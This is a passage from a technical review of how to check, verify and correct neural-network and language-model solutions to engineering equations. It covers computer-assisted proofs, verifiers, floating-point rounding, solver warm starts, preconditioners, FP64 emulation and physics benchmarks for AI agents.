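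They also tested the method on a three-dimensional jet-engine bracket. A published solution differed from their own finite-element solution by at most 8.1e-8 millimetres, averaged over each of four patches of the surface. The formula $g^\top r$ reproduced these differences almost exactly. A simpler bound, using only the overall sizes of $g$ and $r$, gave limits between 1.7e-5 and 3.7e-4 millimetres. Neither result limits the published solution's difference from the bracket's true displacement, because that also requires a bound on the finite-element solution's own error, which is missing in three dimensions.

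For a single linear problem, Anwer and colleagues claim no advantage over an ordinary finite-element calculation. They see the benefit when one network supplies approximate solutions for many loads or shapes.

### Verifying the network itself

Some applications, such as control systems, rely on the network's own output. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network has a property for every input in a range, for example that the temperature it predicts never exceeds a limit. The simplest verifiers pass intervals through the network layer by layer.

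A network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1 might compute $\text{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$. Its output rises to 0.5 and falls back to 0. The first neuron's range is [0, 1] and the second's is [0, 0.5], so the verifier can only prove that the output lies between −1 and 1. If it splits the input range into 100 pieces, the proven upper limit falls to 0.51. With six inputs, splitting each into 100 pieces would take a trillion calculations. Better verifiers track how the neurons depend on one another and need far fewer pieces, but the difficulty still grows quickly with the size of the network.

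For physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), a verifier can bound the residual instead of the output. Shavit and colleagues cite a method by Eiras and others that does this over continuous regions. They also cite TorchLean, a project to formalise networks and their derivatives in Lean.

Many verifiers treat the network as a function of real numbers, but the computer runs it in floating point. Suppose one layer adds 100,000,000 to $x$ and the next subtracts it again. In exact arithmetic, the output equals $x$, so a verifier can correctly prove that the output is at least 0.5 whenever $x$ is. In single precision, neighbouring numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so the computer rounds a small $x$ away and returns 0. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues used large weights in a similar way to build a network that fooled a verifier. The same year, Jia and Rinard found altered images that ordinary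 image classifiers misclassified, even though a verifier had proved the classifiers robust to such changes.

A sound proof has to include the rounding in the network as it is actually run. When a neuron adds $n$ products, the rounding error is at most about $nu$ times the sum of their absolute values, where $u$ is the unit roundoff. For 1,000 products in single precision, that is 0.006% of the sum, which a verifier can add to its bounds at each layer. If the additions use BF16, $nu$ is about 4, so the bound is useless. The proof must also hold for any order of addition, because the order can differ between processors.

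Converting the network's solution to cosines or splines, as in the fluid work, avoids these problems because nobody has to run the network afterwards. This works for a PINN that solves one equation in a few dimensions, but it is rarely practical for a surrogate with many inputs.

### Mistakes in the proofs

Computer-assisted proofs can contain ordinary programming errors. Zheng (2026), in *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit*, compared a published proof about the Boussinesq equations with its code, line by line. The proof, which is separate from Chen and Hou's, was meant to show that a linearised problem has an inverse, apart from one direction. This is the step that provides $K$. Zheng found 11 defects that affect the proof, including these:

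- The program uses the 24th coefficient in a place that needs the 25th.
- One bound holds only if a certain number is below 0.25. The program tests a number five times smaller, and the correct one is above 0.75.
- A contribution that could be as large as 5.3 enters a later sum as 3.
- The program allows 0.0002 for the terms it leaves out of a sum, but the first eleven of those terms already add up to more.

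The program used exact arithmetic, so higher precision would not have prevented any of these mistakes. Peer review also failed to catch them, and Zheng found no published correction as of 13 August 2026. The audit shows only that the published calculation does not prove the theorem, which could still be true.

Rychlik's paper, which is meant to teach the method, has a similar problem. Its example is a solver whose time step is too large. The true solution decays to zero, but the computed one ends up cycling through four values. To prove this, the program follows small boxes of possible values until each lands near the cycle. However, the printed code tests only one point in each box. One of the regions that the paper describes as safe runs from 5.91 to 8.51 on the vertical axis, so it includes the point 8.31, which the paper says the solver sends to zero. The conclusion may well be right,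 but the program does not prove it.

Formal checking removes many such errors, but only from the parts it covers. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the written one. Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that OpenAI's Lean proof of Navier–Stokes blow-up does not correspond to its written proof. For a safety case, a second team should therefore write its own program to check the main numerical bounds, because rerunning the original code would repeat its mistakes.

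### Where proofs stop being practical

The number of dimensions is the most immediate limit. The water-wave certificate needed 2 million grid points for one variable. The same spacing in two dimensions would need 4 trillion points, and the calculation would take more than 600 years at the same speed. A better method could use a much coarser grid. Mathematicians have completed proofs for two- and three-dimensional flows, but each took a great deal of analysis specific to that problem, which an engineer cannot expect to repeat for every new component.

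Turbulence is harder still, because the bounds grow exponentially with time. If the growth rate $\ell$ is 1, reducing the residual from 1e-6 to 1e-13 keeps a bound useful for only about 16 more units of time. After that, the bound cannot show whether long-run averages, such as the drag, are still accurate.

All these methods also need a known equation. A surrogate trained on measurements has no residual to bound, so its users have to rely on statistical tests. Even with a known equation, the proof covers only approximation and rounding errors, not modelling error. If a material's stiffness is uncertain by 5%, the engineer can enter it as an interval, but the guaranteed range must then include the answer for every stiffness in that interval.

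## Using a classical method to correct the network

When a proof is impractical, an engineer can use a classical solver to correct the network's quick first answer until it satisfies the equations closely enough. Like a proof, this method works only if the equations are known.

### The stopping test sets the precision

Once a solver has divided the domain into pieces, a linear problem becomes $Au = b$, where $u$ holds the unknown values. An iterative solver improves a trial answer $\hat{u}$ step by step, and it usually stops when the relative residual $\lVert b - A\hat{u}\rVert/\lVert b\rVert$ falls below a tolerance $\tau$. At that point,

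$$\text{relative error} \le \kappa\,\tau,$$

where $\kappa$ is the condition number of $A$. The bound is the same whatever the starting answer, so a poor network makes the solver run longer without making the result less accurate. The tolerance still has to suit the problem. If $\kappa$ is 100,000, a tolerance of 1e-6 guarantees only that the error is at most 10%, while 1e-10 guarantees 0.001%. The solver also cannot remove the error that comes from the grid.

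Many solvers update the residual by a shortcut formula, and rounding can make the updated residual drift from the true one. *Graph Neural Multilevel Preconditioners for Iterative Solvers* (2026) tested learned methods on 867 matrices and counted a run as a failure if the two residuals clearly disagreed. Computing the residual directly at the end takes one multiplication by $A$, about as much work as one iteration.

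### Starting from the network's answer

Suppose each iteration halves the error. From an initial guess of zero, which has a relative error of 1, a solver needs $\log_2(10^{12})$, or about 40, iterations to reach 1e-12. Starting instead from the output of a network with an error of 1e-2 saves $\log_2(100) = 6.6$, or about 7, iterations. The saving is the same for any tolerance below 1e-2, so it is about half of the 13 iterations needed to reach 1e-4. A network ten times more accurate would save only another 3.3. *An overview of machine learning-enhanced iterative methods* (Meng, Zhao and Heinlein, 2026) also notes that a better start generally does not change how fast the solver converges.

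*FEVessel* (2026) measured this effect on 500 simulated pressure vessels. A network predicted the displacements, and three solvers started either from that prediction or from zero. The solvers were conjugate gradients, a standard iterative method for problems such as elasticity; algebraic multigrid, which builds its coarser levels from the matrix; and a combination of the two. The table shows how many times faster each solver reached the same tolerance when it started from the prediction rather than from zero, including the time for the prediction.

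| Solver | Tolerance 1e-2 | Tolerance 1e-3 | Tolerance 1e-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradients | 72 | 3.9 | 1.02 |
| Algebraic multigrid | 7.7 | 9.2 | 2.7 |
| Conjugate gradients with multigrid | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.53 |

The last row is the fairest guide, because the combined solver starting from zero needs 20 iterations to reach 1e-3, compared with 829 for plain conjugate gradients. Starting from zero, the combined solver takes 2.30 seconds per vessel, so the network saves about 0.8 seconds. The time saved equals the 29 hours of training after about 130,000 vessels. *FEVessel* also reports that the network alone is 177 times faster than the solver at a tolerance of 1e-3, but the network's answers had an average residual of 0.021, so they did not meet that tolerance.

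*NOWS* reports cutting run time by 25% to 90% with identical tolerances and stopping tests, though the savings shrank somewhat as the tolerance tightened. It mostly used conjugate gradients, in some cases with simpler preconditioners than multigrid.

Starting from a network's answer can also save no iterations. In a test on perforated plates in *The norm, not the labels* (Cao and Song, 2026), conjugate gradients took an average of 240.4 iterations from zero and 242.5 from the network's prediction. The prediction had an error of about 27% in the energy norm, which measures errors in stress. A possible explanation is that multiplying by $A$ greatly enlarges the jagged part of an error, so for these plates such a prediction could start with a residual up to about 100 times that of the zero guess. Cao and Song did not record the starting residuals needed to confirm this. They also tested an early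 network with half the usual training.

### Starting Newton's method

For nonlinear equations, most solvers use Newton's method, which solves a linearised problem at each step. Close to the solution, the error follows

$$e_{k+1} \approx C e_k^2.$$

If $C$ is near 1, an error of 1e-2 becomes 1e-4, then 1e-8, then 1e-16, so three steps are enough. Starting from 1e-1 takes only one more step. But if $C$ is 100, an error of 1e-2 stays at 1e-2 and a larger one grows, so the starting error has to be below $1/C$.

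Engineers often find a close enough starting guess for Newton's method by continuation: they solve an easy version of the problem, then raise the load or flow speed in small steps. A network can replace those steps. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Spectrally Safe Neural Operator Warm-Starts for Large-Scale Newton Solvers* on flow in a square cavity at a Reynolds number of 7,500. Continuation took 65 iterations and 920 seconds. Starting from the network's answer, Newton's method took 8 iterations and 84 seconds, which is 11 times faster. Both ended with residuals of about 1e-12 or less. On a three-dimensional elastic problem with 6.4 million unknowns, starting from the network's answer was up to 5.4 times faster than continuation.

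However, a poor starting guess can make Newton's method fail. When Oh and colleagues stopped training the cavity network at an error of 5%, Newton's method failed at four of the five Reynolds numbers they tried. For a stretched block of nearly incompressible material, it failed at all seven loads when conjugate gradients solved the linearised problems, even though the network's average error was only 0.3%. In some places the network's prediction shrank the material to 40% of its original volume, while the true minimum was 80%. These local errors gave the linearised matrix negative eigenvalues, and conjugate gradients needs them all to be positive. After further training with a penalty on volume changes, Newton's method converged at six of the seven loads with conjugate gradients and at all seven with two other linear solvers.

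Such failures are easy to detect because the residual stays large, and the user can go back to continuation. Newton's method can also converge to the wrong one of several solutions, which is harder to notice. A compressed column, for example, can stay straight or buckle to either side. All three shapes satisfy the equations with a tiny residual, so the engineer has to check separately that the solution is stable and physically reachable.

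### Learned preconditioners

A preconditioner $M$ changes the problem to $M^{-1}Au = M^{-1}b$, which has the same solution but, if $M$ is well chosen, a smaller condition number $\kappa$. The standard error bound for conjugate gradients shrinks by a factor of $(\sqrt{\kappa}-1)/(\sqrt{\kappa}+1)$ at each iteration. When $\kappa$ is 10,000, this factor is 0.98, and the bound takes about 1,400 iterations to reach 1e-12. When $\kappa$ is 100, the factor is 0.82, and the bound takes about 140 iterations. A good preconditioner makes every iteration reduce the error more, which a better starting guess does not, and it remains useful at tight tolerances.

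Conjugate gradients is guaranteed to converge only if the preconditioner is linear, symmetric and positive definite (*Accelerating Conjugate Gradient Solvers for Homogenization Problems with Unitary Neural Operators*, 2025). An ordinary network is not linear. One solution is a flexible solver such as FGMRES, which allows the preconditioner to vary but needs more memory. Another is to have the network produce the entries of a matrix. In *Learning Sparse Approximate Inverse Preconditioners for Conjugate Gradient Solvers on GPUs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a network to output a sparse matrix $G$ and used $GG^\top + \varepsilon I$ as the preconditioner, which always meets the three conditions. This cut the solution time on GPUs by 40% to 53%.

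Even an inaccurate network can help a classical solver. The network in *Neural Network Preconditioning* (2026) was poor at solving the Helmholtz equation, which describes waves of a fixed frequency, by itself, but it made FGMRES, a classical iterative solver, converge faster.

Iteration counts can exaggerate the benefit, because running a network at every iteration takes time. In *Born-Preconditioned Learning for Iterative Neural PDE Solvers* (2026), the best learned method needed 37 iterations and a simple classical method needed 1,124, but each learned iteration took about 28 times as long, so the total time fell only from 0.086 to 0.078 seconds. According to *When can a neural operator replace a coarse solve?* (2026), the computation for some network designs grows with the square of the number of unknowns, so these designs are unlikely to compete with multigrid on very large problems.

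### Alternating network and classical steps

Some methods call the network repeatedly while the solver runs. *A Hybrid Iterative Numerical Transferable Solver (HINTS) for PDEs* (Zhang, Kahana and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best known of these, which combines a DeepONet with a classical method such as damped Jacobi. Each Jacobi step corrects each value using its neighbours. At regular intervals, HINTS replaces a Jacobi step with a call to the network, which takes the current residual and returns a correction for the whole solution.

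The combination works because the network and the classical method remove different errors. On a one-dimensional grid of 30 intervals, damped Jacobi with the common damping factor of 2/3 removes about two thirds of the most jagged error at every iteration. But it removes only 0.37% of the smoothest error, so reducing that error tenfold takes about 630 iterations. Networks, because of spectral bias, reduce smooth error faster than jagged error.

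Zhang and colleagues tested a similar problem, using the network for one in every 25 steps. After 400 iterations, the error was about 1e-2 with Jacobi alone and about 1e-4 with Jacobi started from the network's answer. HINTS reached about 1e-16 in roughly 200 iterations. This test shows how the method works, but not that it is fast in practice, because a direct solver handles 30 unknowns almost instantly. On larger problems, multigrid also removes smooth errors quickly.

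HINTS stops when the residual is small, which is safer than stopping when the answer no longer changes. *Are Deep Learning Based Hybrid PDE Solvers Reliable?* (Wu, van Beek and colleagues, 2026) found that hybrid methods like HINTS can get stuck at "false fixed points", where both the network steps and the classical steps barely change the answer but the residual is still large. The paper's remedy is to combine recent answers so that the residual is as small as possible.

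In a small test, Oh and colleagues saw a related problem when they called an imperfect network before every Newton step. Each Newton step reduced the residual to about 1e-8, but the next network call raised it above 1e-4 again. An alternating method should therefore stop using the network once its corrections no longer reduce the residual.

*Automatic discovery of optimal meta-solvers for time-dependent nonlinear PDEs* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best combinations were about 3.6 times faster than plain conjugate gradients. But these combinations also included algebraic multigrid, so it is unclear how much of the speedup came from the network.

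### Networks that supply part of the equation

A simulation grid is often too coarse for small eddies or individual clouds, so the solver needs an extra term for their average effect. If a network $N$ supplies this term, the solver works on

$$Au = b + N(u).$$

When a network supplies part of an equation, a classical solver can reduce the equation's residual to 1e-12 without removing the network's error. For example, if the network makes the heat source in a bar 5% too strong everywhere, the computed temperature rise will be 5% too large, however small the residual is.

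Conventional turbulence models have the same weakness, since their errors are also modelling errors. But engineers know from decades of use where the common ones fail, and they can inspect the formulas. To check a learned term, they have to run it over many steps and compare the results with measurements or with a simulation fine enough to work without the term.

*Diff-NekRS* (2026) adds a learned source term to a low-order flow solver. The hybrid ran 5.4 times faster than a high-order solver on flow past a cylinder and 2.5 times faster on a three-dimensional vortex. The hybrid was more accurate than the low-order solver alone, but the speed comparisons with the high-order solver were not made at equal accuracy.

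In *A robust and stable hybrid neural network/finite element method for 2D flows* (2026), a network replaces the solver on the finest grids, which makes the simulation about 2.6 times faster. Computing the residual on the fine grid could reveal the network's error, but reducing that residual to a tight tolerance would require the fine-grid solve that the network replaces.

### Iterative refinement

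Iterative refinement applies the same idea to rounding error. It computes the corrections in low precision and the residuals in high precision:

1. Solve $Au = b$ in low precision.
2. Compute the residual $r = b - A\hat{u}$ in high precision.
3. Solve $Ad = r$ in low precision.
4. Add $d$ to $\hat{u}$ in high precision, and repeat from step 2.

For example, a three-digit calculator gives 0.333 as the solution of $3x = 1$. The exact residual is $1 - 0.999 = 0.001$. Solving $3d = 0.001$ on the same calculator gives 0.000333, and adding this to 0.333 gives 0.333333. Each round adds about three correct digits, even though the calculator never handles more than three.

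For a matrix with condition number $\kappa$, each round of refinement multiplies the error by roughly $\kappa u$, where $u$ is the unit roundoff of the lower-precision format. If $\kappa$ is 1,000 and the corrections use FP32, this factor is about 6e-5, and a few rounds reduce the error to around 1e-13, the limit for FP64 residuals at this $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is above about 17 million, the factor exceeds 1 and simple refinement in FP32 fails.

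A network can replace the low-precision solve, as in HINTS, but the residual must still be computed in high precision, like the remainders in staged training.

### FP64 on recent AI chips

AI chips have become much faster in low-precision formats but have gained almost no speed in FP64. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU performs 33 trillion FP64 operations a second, according to TechBriefly (2026), one trillion fewer than the four-year-old H100. These figures are for the general-purpose units, whereas the 67 trillion quoted earlier for the H100 is for its matrix units. Software emulation raises Rubin's rate for FP64 matrix multiplication to as much as 200 trillion.

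The emulation uses the Ozaki scheme, which splits each number into short pieces that low-precision units can multiply exactly. In decimals, $1234 \times 5678$ becomes

$$(12\times 56)\times 10^4 + (12\times 78 + 34\times 56)\times 10^2 + 34\times 78 = 7{,}006{,}652.$$

Each small product has only two-digit factors, and the computer needs high precision only to add the products. The number of products grows with the square of the number of pieces. A newer version, Ozaki II, avoids this growth by computing the remainders of the final result after division by several small numbers. Together, these remainders determine the result.

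Emulation can be as accurate as real FP64. On 8-bit units, with enough pieces, *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) obtained errors no larger than those of ordinary FP64 multiplication, and *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) did the same on 4-bit units. Accuracy also depends on how the software rounds. *Ozaki 2.5* (2026) points out that existing accuracy proofs assume rounding to the nearest value and do not automatically cover versions that cut digits off.

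Opinions in scientific computing are mixed. At a supercomputing conference in 2025, Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers, noted that 64-bit performance had not improved over the previous generation. AMD, a competitor of NVIDIA, has reservations about how well emulation works in real applications, according to TechBriefly. In *Beyond double precision*, Bayraktar (2025) makes NVIDIA's case that emulation and mixed-precision algorithms can give scientists much higher throughput. NVIDIA (2026) says the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre, the US National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center and Los Alamos National Laboratory will use Rubin systems.

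The best evidence from a full application also comes from the vendor. NVIDIA reports that emulation made Quantum Espresso, a program for simulating materials, 1.5 times faster. With 39-bit significands it was nearly three times faster, and the results agreed to 12 significant digits.

Emulation speeds up the multiplication of dense matrices, as in some second-order training methods. It does little for the sparse matrices in most engineering solvers, which are limited by memory speed. Each stored entry takes about 12 bytes and needs two operations, so Rubin's memory, at 22 terabytes a second, can supply data for only about 4 trillion operations a second. The native FP64 units can already do eight times that, so the lack of progress in FP64 matters much less for these solvers than it first appears.

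### When to fall back to the solver

For a linear problem with a known equation, a workable rule is:

1. Compute the residual of the network's answer directly in FP64. Accept the answer if the residual times $\kappa$, or times a smaller proved constant, is within the relative error allowed.
2. Otherwise, run the solver from the network's answer until it passes the same test.
3. If it has not passed after the usual number of iterations, discard the answer and start again from the standard guess.

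*Pretrain Finite Element Method* (2026) uses a residual check of this kind to decide whether to run the solver. The check takes about as long as one iteration, and plain conjugate gradients needed 829 iterations for the pressure vessels, so the check takes roughly 0.1% of that solver's time. The prediction took 0.013 seconds, less than 1% of the best solver's time. If the rule reaches step 3, the total time is about twice that of a normal solve. For a nonlinear problem, the standard starting point in step 3 comes from continuation, and the test in step 1 needs a proved bound.

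For elastic structures, Cao and Song suggest an additional check on whether the energy $\tfrac{1}{2}\hat{u}^\top A\hat{u} - b^\top\hat{u}$ is positive. A positive value means the prediction is worse in the energy norm than predicting no displacement at all, so the check catches only gross failures. On 12,333 predictions for new plates, the average energy over four loads was positive for none from a network trained on the energy but for 2,904 from a graph network trained on displacements.

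It also suggests a simple repair, multiplying the prediction by $b^\top\hat{u}/(\hat{u}^\top A\hat{u})$. This scaling never increases the energy-norm error. It reduced the average displacement error from 26% to 8% on a finer mesh than any used in training.

A surrogate for a complex code usually has no residual that is quick to compute, so the trigger has to be based on its inputs and prediction. In the cladding example, the analyst could run the detailed code whenever an input lies outside the training range or the predicted temperature is within 15 °C of the 1,204 °C limit. With a mean of 980 °C and a standard deviation of 70 °C, the temperature test would send about 140 of every 100,000 cases back to the code. A wider band would be safer, since the surrogate may be least accurate near the limit. A 50 °C band would send back about 650 cases.

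## Checking numbers and code from language models

An engineer can also ask a language model for a number, or for a program that computes it. A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a few digits. It may write the digits of the answer itself, pass the calculation to an existing calculator or solver, or write a new program and run it, and each method is prone to different errors.

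### How the errors enter

When a model writes the digits itself, it predicts each token from the text so far. It starts with the leading digits, although carries in arithmetic run from right to left. For example, 333,333 × 3 is 999,999, but 333,334 × 3 is 1,000,002. Changing the last digit of the input changes the first digit of the answer, which the model has to write first. Writing out the intermediate steps helps, but each step can introduce an error. If a calculation takes 200 steps and each has a 99.9% chance of being right, the whole calculation is right only 82% of the time.

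A wrong token can change any digit of a number, not just the last ones as a rounding error does. The basic training loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the right token, so when the answer is 1, it penalizes a guess of 9 no more than a guess of 2.

The digits can also vary from run to run. Most services choose tokens partly at random. Even without this randomness, the order of additions inside the network can change with the hardware or with the number of requests a server handles together, and rounding can make the sum depend on that order. In BF16, the numbers just above 256 are 2 apart, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Many processors add in single precision before rounding to BF16, which shrinks these differences but does not remove them. If two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and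 everything the model writes afterwards may change too.

Language models do not provide reliable error bars either. Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, describes a new method by Coveney and Edeling that estimates how uncertainty in a network's weights affects some of its predictions. Nobody has yet shown that the method can detect a chatbot's invented answers.

When a language model uses a calculator or solver, the arithmetic is as accurate as the tool, but the model can set up the wrong calculation. The sine of 30 is 0.5 in degrees and −0.988 in radians, and a calculator gives either to full precision. Default settings can also mislead. SciPy, a widely used Python library, has a differential equation solver whose default relative tolerance is 1e-3, so an answer printed with sixteen digits may have only about three correct.

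A new program adds the risk of an unstable method. For heat spreading along a bar, the simplest scheme computes each new temperature from the old ones at that point and its two neighbours. With diffusivity $\alpha$, time step $\Delta t$ and grid spacing $h$, it is stable only if

$$r = \frac{\alpha\,\Delta t}{h^2} \le \frac{1}{2}.$$

At $r = 0.6$, the most jagged error grows by a factor of 1.4 at every step. A rounding error of 1e-16 is only 2e-9 after 50 steps, so a short trial would look perfect, but it reaches 0.04 after 100 steps and about 800,000 after 150. An agent (a language model that can run programs and use other tools) could cause this by halving the grid spacing to improve accuracy without shortening the time step, which multiplies $r$ by four. This failure is easy to see in a long run, but a length in millimetres where the program expects metres can produce smooth, plausible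 curves.

### Teaching a network an exact algorithm

Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, tested whether a network can carry out a numerical algorithm precisely without a tool. The task was to solve 20 consistent equations in 5 unknowns, $Ax = b$. The classical method they hoped the network would learn is gradient descent, which repeats

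$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \eta A^\top(Ax_i - b)$$

with a fixed step size $\eta$ until the answer stops improving.

They first trained transformers, the design behind today's language models. The best had a typical error of about 1e-4 (a mean squared error of about 1e-8), whereas single precision would allow about 1e-7. Going from 32 to 64 layers made very little difference. The transformers' accuracy also depended heavily on the size of the numbers they had seen in training. Because the problem is linear, multiplying the inputs by 10 should multiply the error by about 10, but it multiplied a transformer's typical error by about 10,000.

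Multiplication was part of the difficulty. Two-layer transformers learned to copy values and form weighted sums with a typical error of 1e-4, but even eight-layer transformers multiplied numbers only to within about 1e-3. Transformers combine information from different positions through attention, a step whose weights are exponentials scaled to add up to 1. Liu and colleagues proved that a single attention layer cannot square every number exactly. The proof does not rule out close approximations, such as the four-neuron multiplier described earlier.

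The researchers then switched to networks built entirely from polynomial operations, which can multiply exactly apart from rounding error. With weights set by hand, such a network carried out gradient descent with a mean squared error of 1e-13, even with 100 layers. But when they trained it on the whole problem, it did no better than a transformer.

To get further, Liu and colleagues had to make the task easier and reduce the noise in training. They trained the network to perform only one step of gradient descent, but training still stalled. Each update used a small random batch of problems, and once the loss was tiny, the differences between batches outweighed the useful part of the gradient. Their software therefore compared the gradients from several batches. When the gradients agreed, it gradually reduced the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move, so that the weights could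 settle. When the gradients disagreed, it raised the rate to move the weights out of the region where they were stuck. Averaging successive updates reduced the noise further.

The trained network performed a single step with a mean squared error of 1e-13. When run repeatedly in an ordinary loop, it solved complete problems with a typical error of about 1e-6. It could learn up to four steps at once, though less accurately, but could not learn the complete algorithm. A second polynomial design, linear attention, matched this accuracy on familiar problems but was almost as unreliable as a transformer on unfamiliar ones.

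The successful version therefore ran the loop in ordinary code. A language model that calls a standard least-squares routine does none of the arithmetic itself, and it gets close to full double precision on a well-conditioned problem without special training.

### The cost of one more digit

In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025) argue that making language models larger cannot make them reliable enough for science. They use measurements that OpenAI published in 2020, in which the loss fell as a power of the resources used, with a small exponent. If the error falls as $C^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is the amount of computing, reducing it tenfold takes $10^{1/\alpha}$ times as much computing.

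| Method | Exponent $\alpha$ | Resources for one more digit |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order grid method in one dimension | 2 | 3.2 times |
| Monte Carlo (random sampling) | 0.5 | 100 times |
| Language model, generous estimate | 0.1 | 10 billion times |
| Language model, exponent measured for computing | 0.05 | 1e20 times |

The arithmetic is right, but it describes the loss, not the error in a calculated number. Suppose a model gives the correct digit a probability of 60% and always writes the most probable token. Raising that probability to 90% cuts the loss on this token from 0.51 to 0.11 without changing the answer. Coveney and Succi concede that the loss is only a "pseudo-metric", but they expect the difference between loss and error to disappear when models have to do quantitative work.

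Critics replied that the measured exponents are small because the loss has a floor. The loss above the floor falls with an exponent of about 1/3. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, answer that the floor dominates for large data sets, so the total loss still falls very slowly, and halving it at an exponent of 0.1 takes 1,024 times the resources. This defends their claim about the loss but weakens its connection with numerical error, because much of the floor probably reflects real uncertainty in language rather than mistakes in calculation. Reducing the loss above the floor tenfold would take 1,000 times the resources at an exponent of 1/3, compared with ten billion times at 0.1.

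Tool use is a more serious problem for the argument. A double-precision solver returns sixteen digits whatever the language model's size, and how many are correct depends on the problem and the method. The model's size affects the chance that it sets up the calculation correctly, which has to be measured separately. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues that each task has a maximum reliability that no model can exceed, and that writing one token at a time lowers this limit further because errors compound. But having a program do the arithmetic changes the task, and the program's output can reveal an earlier mistake.

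Coveney and Succi discuss agents only briefly. They doubt that agents can overcome the limits of their language models, but they see promise in systems where a model proposes ideas and other software evaluates them. Much of the later progress has come from such systems.

### How often agents get the answer right

The best test of their prediction is *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026), which collected 50 unpublished research calculations from physicists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Each problem has a definite answer that is hard to guess, usually a number, and the agents could write and run code. The table shows how many problems they solved.

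| Agent | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's calculations cost $2.33 each on average. It missed only one, which required finding an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other agent solved it either. For well-defined calculations, the best agents have already made Coveney and Succi's claim that scientific reliability is "intractable by any reasonable measure" out of date. The test did not measure the accuracy of digits that a model writes unaided, because code was always available.

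A score of 49 out of 50 is also weaker evidence for a safety decision than it looks. Each agent attempted each problem once under each condition. Even if the problems were a random sample of an engineer's work, one failure in 50 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 9%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take 299 successes in a row.

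Chandra and colleagues describe several mistakes by language models, none of which was a rounding error. Opus took the starting data from a published paper instead of using the data specified in the question. On another problem, it drew the same wrong conclusion about how fast a series converges both with and without web search, so asking Opus twice would not have exposed the mistake. Gemini and GLM used formulas for five dimensions in a four-dimensional problem. GLM also made a sign error early in a set of linked problems, and the error spread through the rest.

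The graders also found errors in the experts' own solutions. In several cases, GPT-6 Astra's answer looked wrong at first but turned out to be right once the experts corrected theirs. An error that an expert and an agent shared would have gone unnoticed, and some of the experts had used AI tools.

Models scored lower on a second benchmark, *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Five models solved between 49% and 68% of problems that asked them to derive published results. Without tools, they solved between 19% and 74% of problems with altered assumptions. Tools helped four of the five, but the models still made conceptual errors and left out arguments. Unlike TheoPhysEval, which grades only the final answer, PHYRD also grades the parts of a solution. A correct number on TheoPhysEval therefore does not prove that every step was sound.

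### Agents and simulation codes

One TheoPhysEval problem is close to ordinary engineering. The agent has to solve the Navier–Stokes equations in a three-dimensional simulation of a fluid flowing over a flat plate at a Reynolds number of 160,000, then measure the spacing of the disturbances near the plate. GPT-6 Astra got the right answer using web search. The machine had only two virtual processors and 4 gigabytes of memory, so this result doesn't show that an agent can simulate the flow around an aircraft.

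Agents have also translated large climate codes, and these translations can be checked against the original programs. *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model* (2026) compares an AI-written C version of the ocean model FESOM2 with the Fortran original over five simulated years. The five-year mean sea-surface temperatures differed by 0.006 °C (root mean square), and the deep ocean did not drift. But the sea-ice velocities had a correlation of about 0.92, which leaves 15% of their variation unexplained, so the close match in temperature is not evidence that the C version reliably predicts where ice will drift.

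Other projects can learn from the tests used on these translations. *FESOM2-JAX v1.0* (2026) describes a further translation for graphics processors. Routines that add many numbers in a different order from the reference had to agree with it to about 1e-12. The translators worked from the C version but compared the finished model with the original Fortran, so that a mistake in either translation could show up.

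Testing routines individually can miss errors in how they connect. *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes a translation of the atmosphere model NICAM. The tests of individual routines read the surface temperature from the reference run, but the complete model had to reconstruct it at start-up, so those tests could not have caught a mistake in the reconstruction. The developers also compared energy and mass budgets over 30 or 60 steps, and people reviewed the order in which the routines ran. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, they judged longer runs by the statistics of sets of ten-day simulations.

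All of these projects had a trusted program to copy, which an agent writing a solver for a new problem does not have. One successful translation also does not show how often agents succeed.

### Where AI belongs in a climate model

In his September essay *Headlines and inside stories* (2026), the Caltech climate scientist Tapio Schneider argues that the answer depends on how soon people can check a prediction. He accepts black-box weather models because people can compare their forecasts with the weather every day. But cities have to build storm drains before they can see whether a climate projection for several decades ahead was right, and an aircraft can be flight-tested only after it is built. In such cases, Schneider argues, trust has to come from an auditable chain of steps from the inputs to the prediction, where each step has known limits and can be tested separately.

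Classical solvers for fluid flow meet this standard for the motions their grids can resolve, because mathematicians have established when the methods are stable and converge. Smaller motions need an approximate model, and learned components fit best here. In a February talk, *Hybrid Physics/AI Model of Turbulence, Convection, & Cloud Feedback in CliMA Model*, Schneider (2026), for example, presented his group's model of these processes, which combines physics and AI and is calibrated directly with observations.

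Recent tests support the case against replacing the whole model. In *AI and climate modeling update*, Gavin Schmidt (2026) reports that networks trained to imitate the atmosphere work well on the short forecasts they were designed for, but give very different and mostly unreliable answers when researchers raise all ocean temperatures by the same amount. Some stop conserving energy. He suggests the networks have learned that tomorrow usually resembles today, which is little help after a sudden change.

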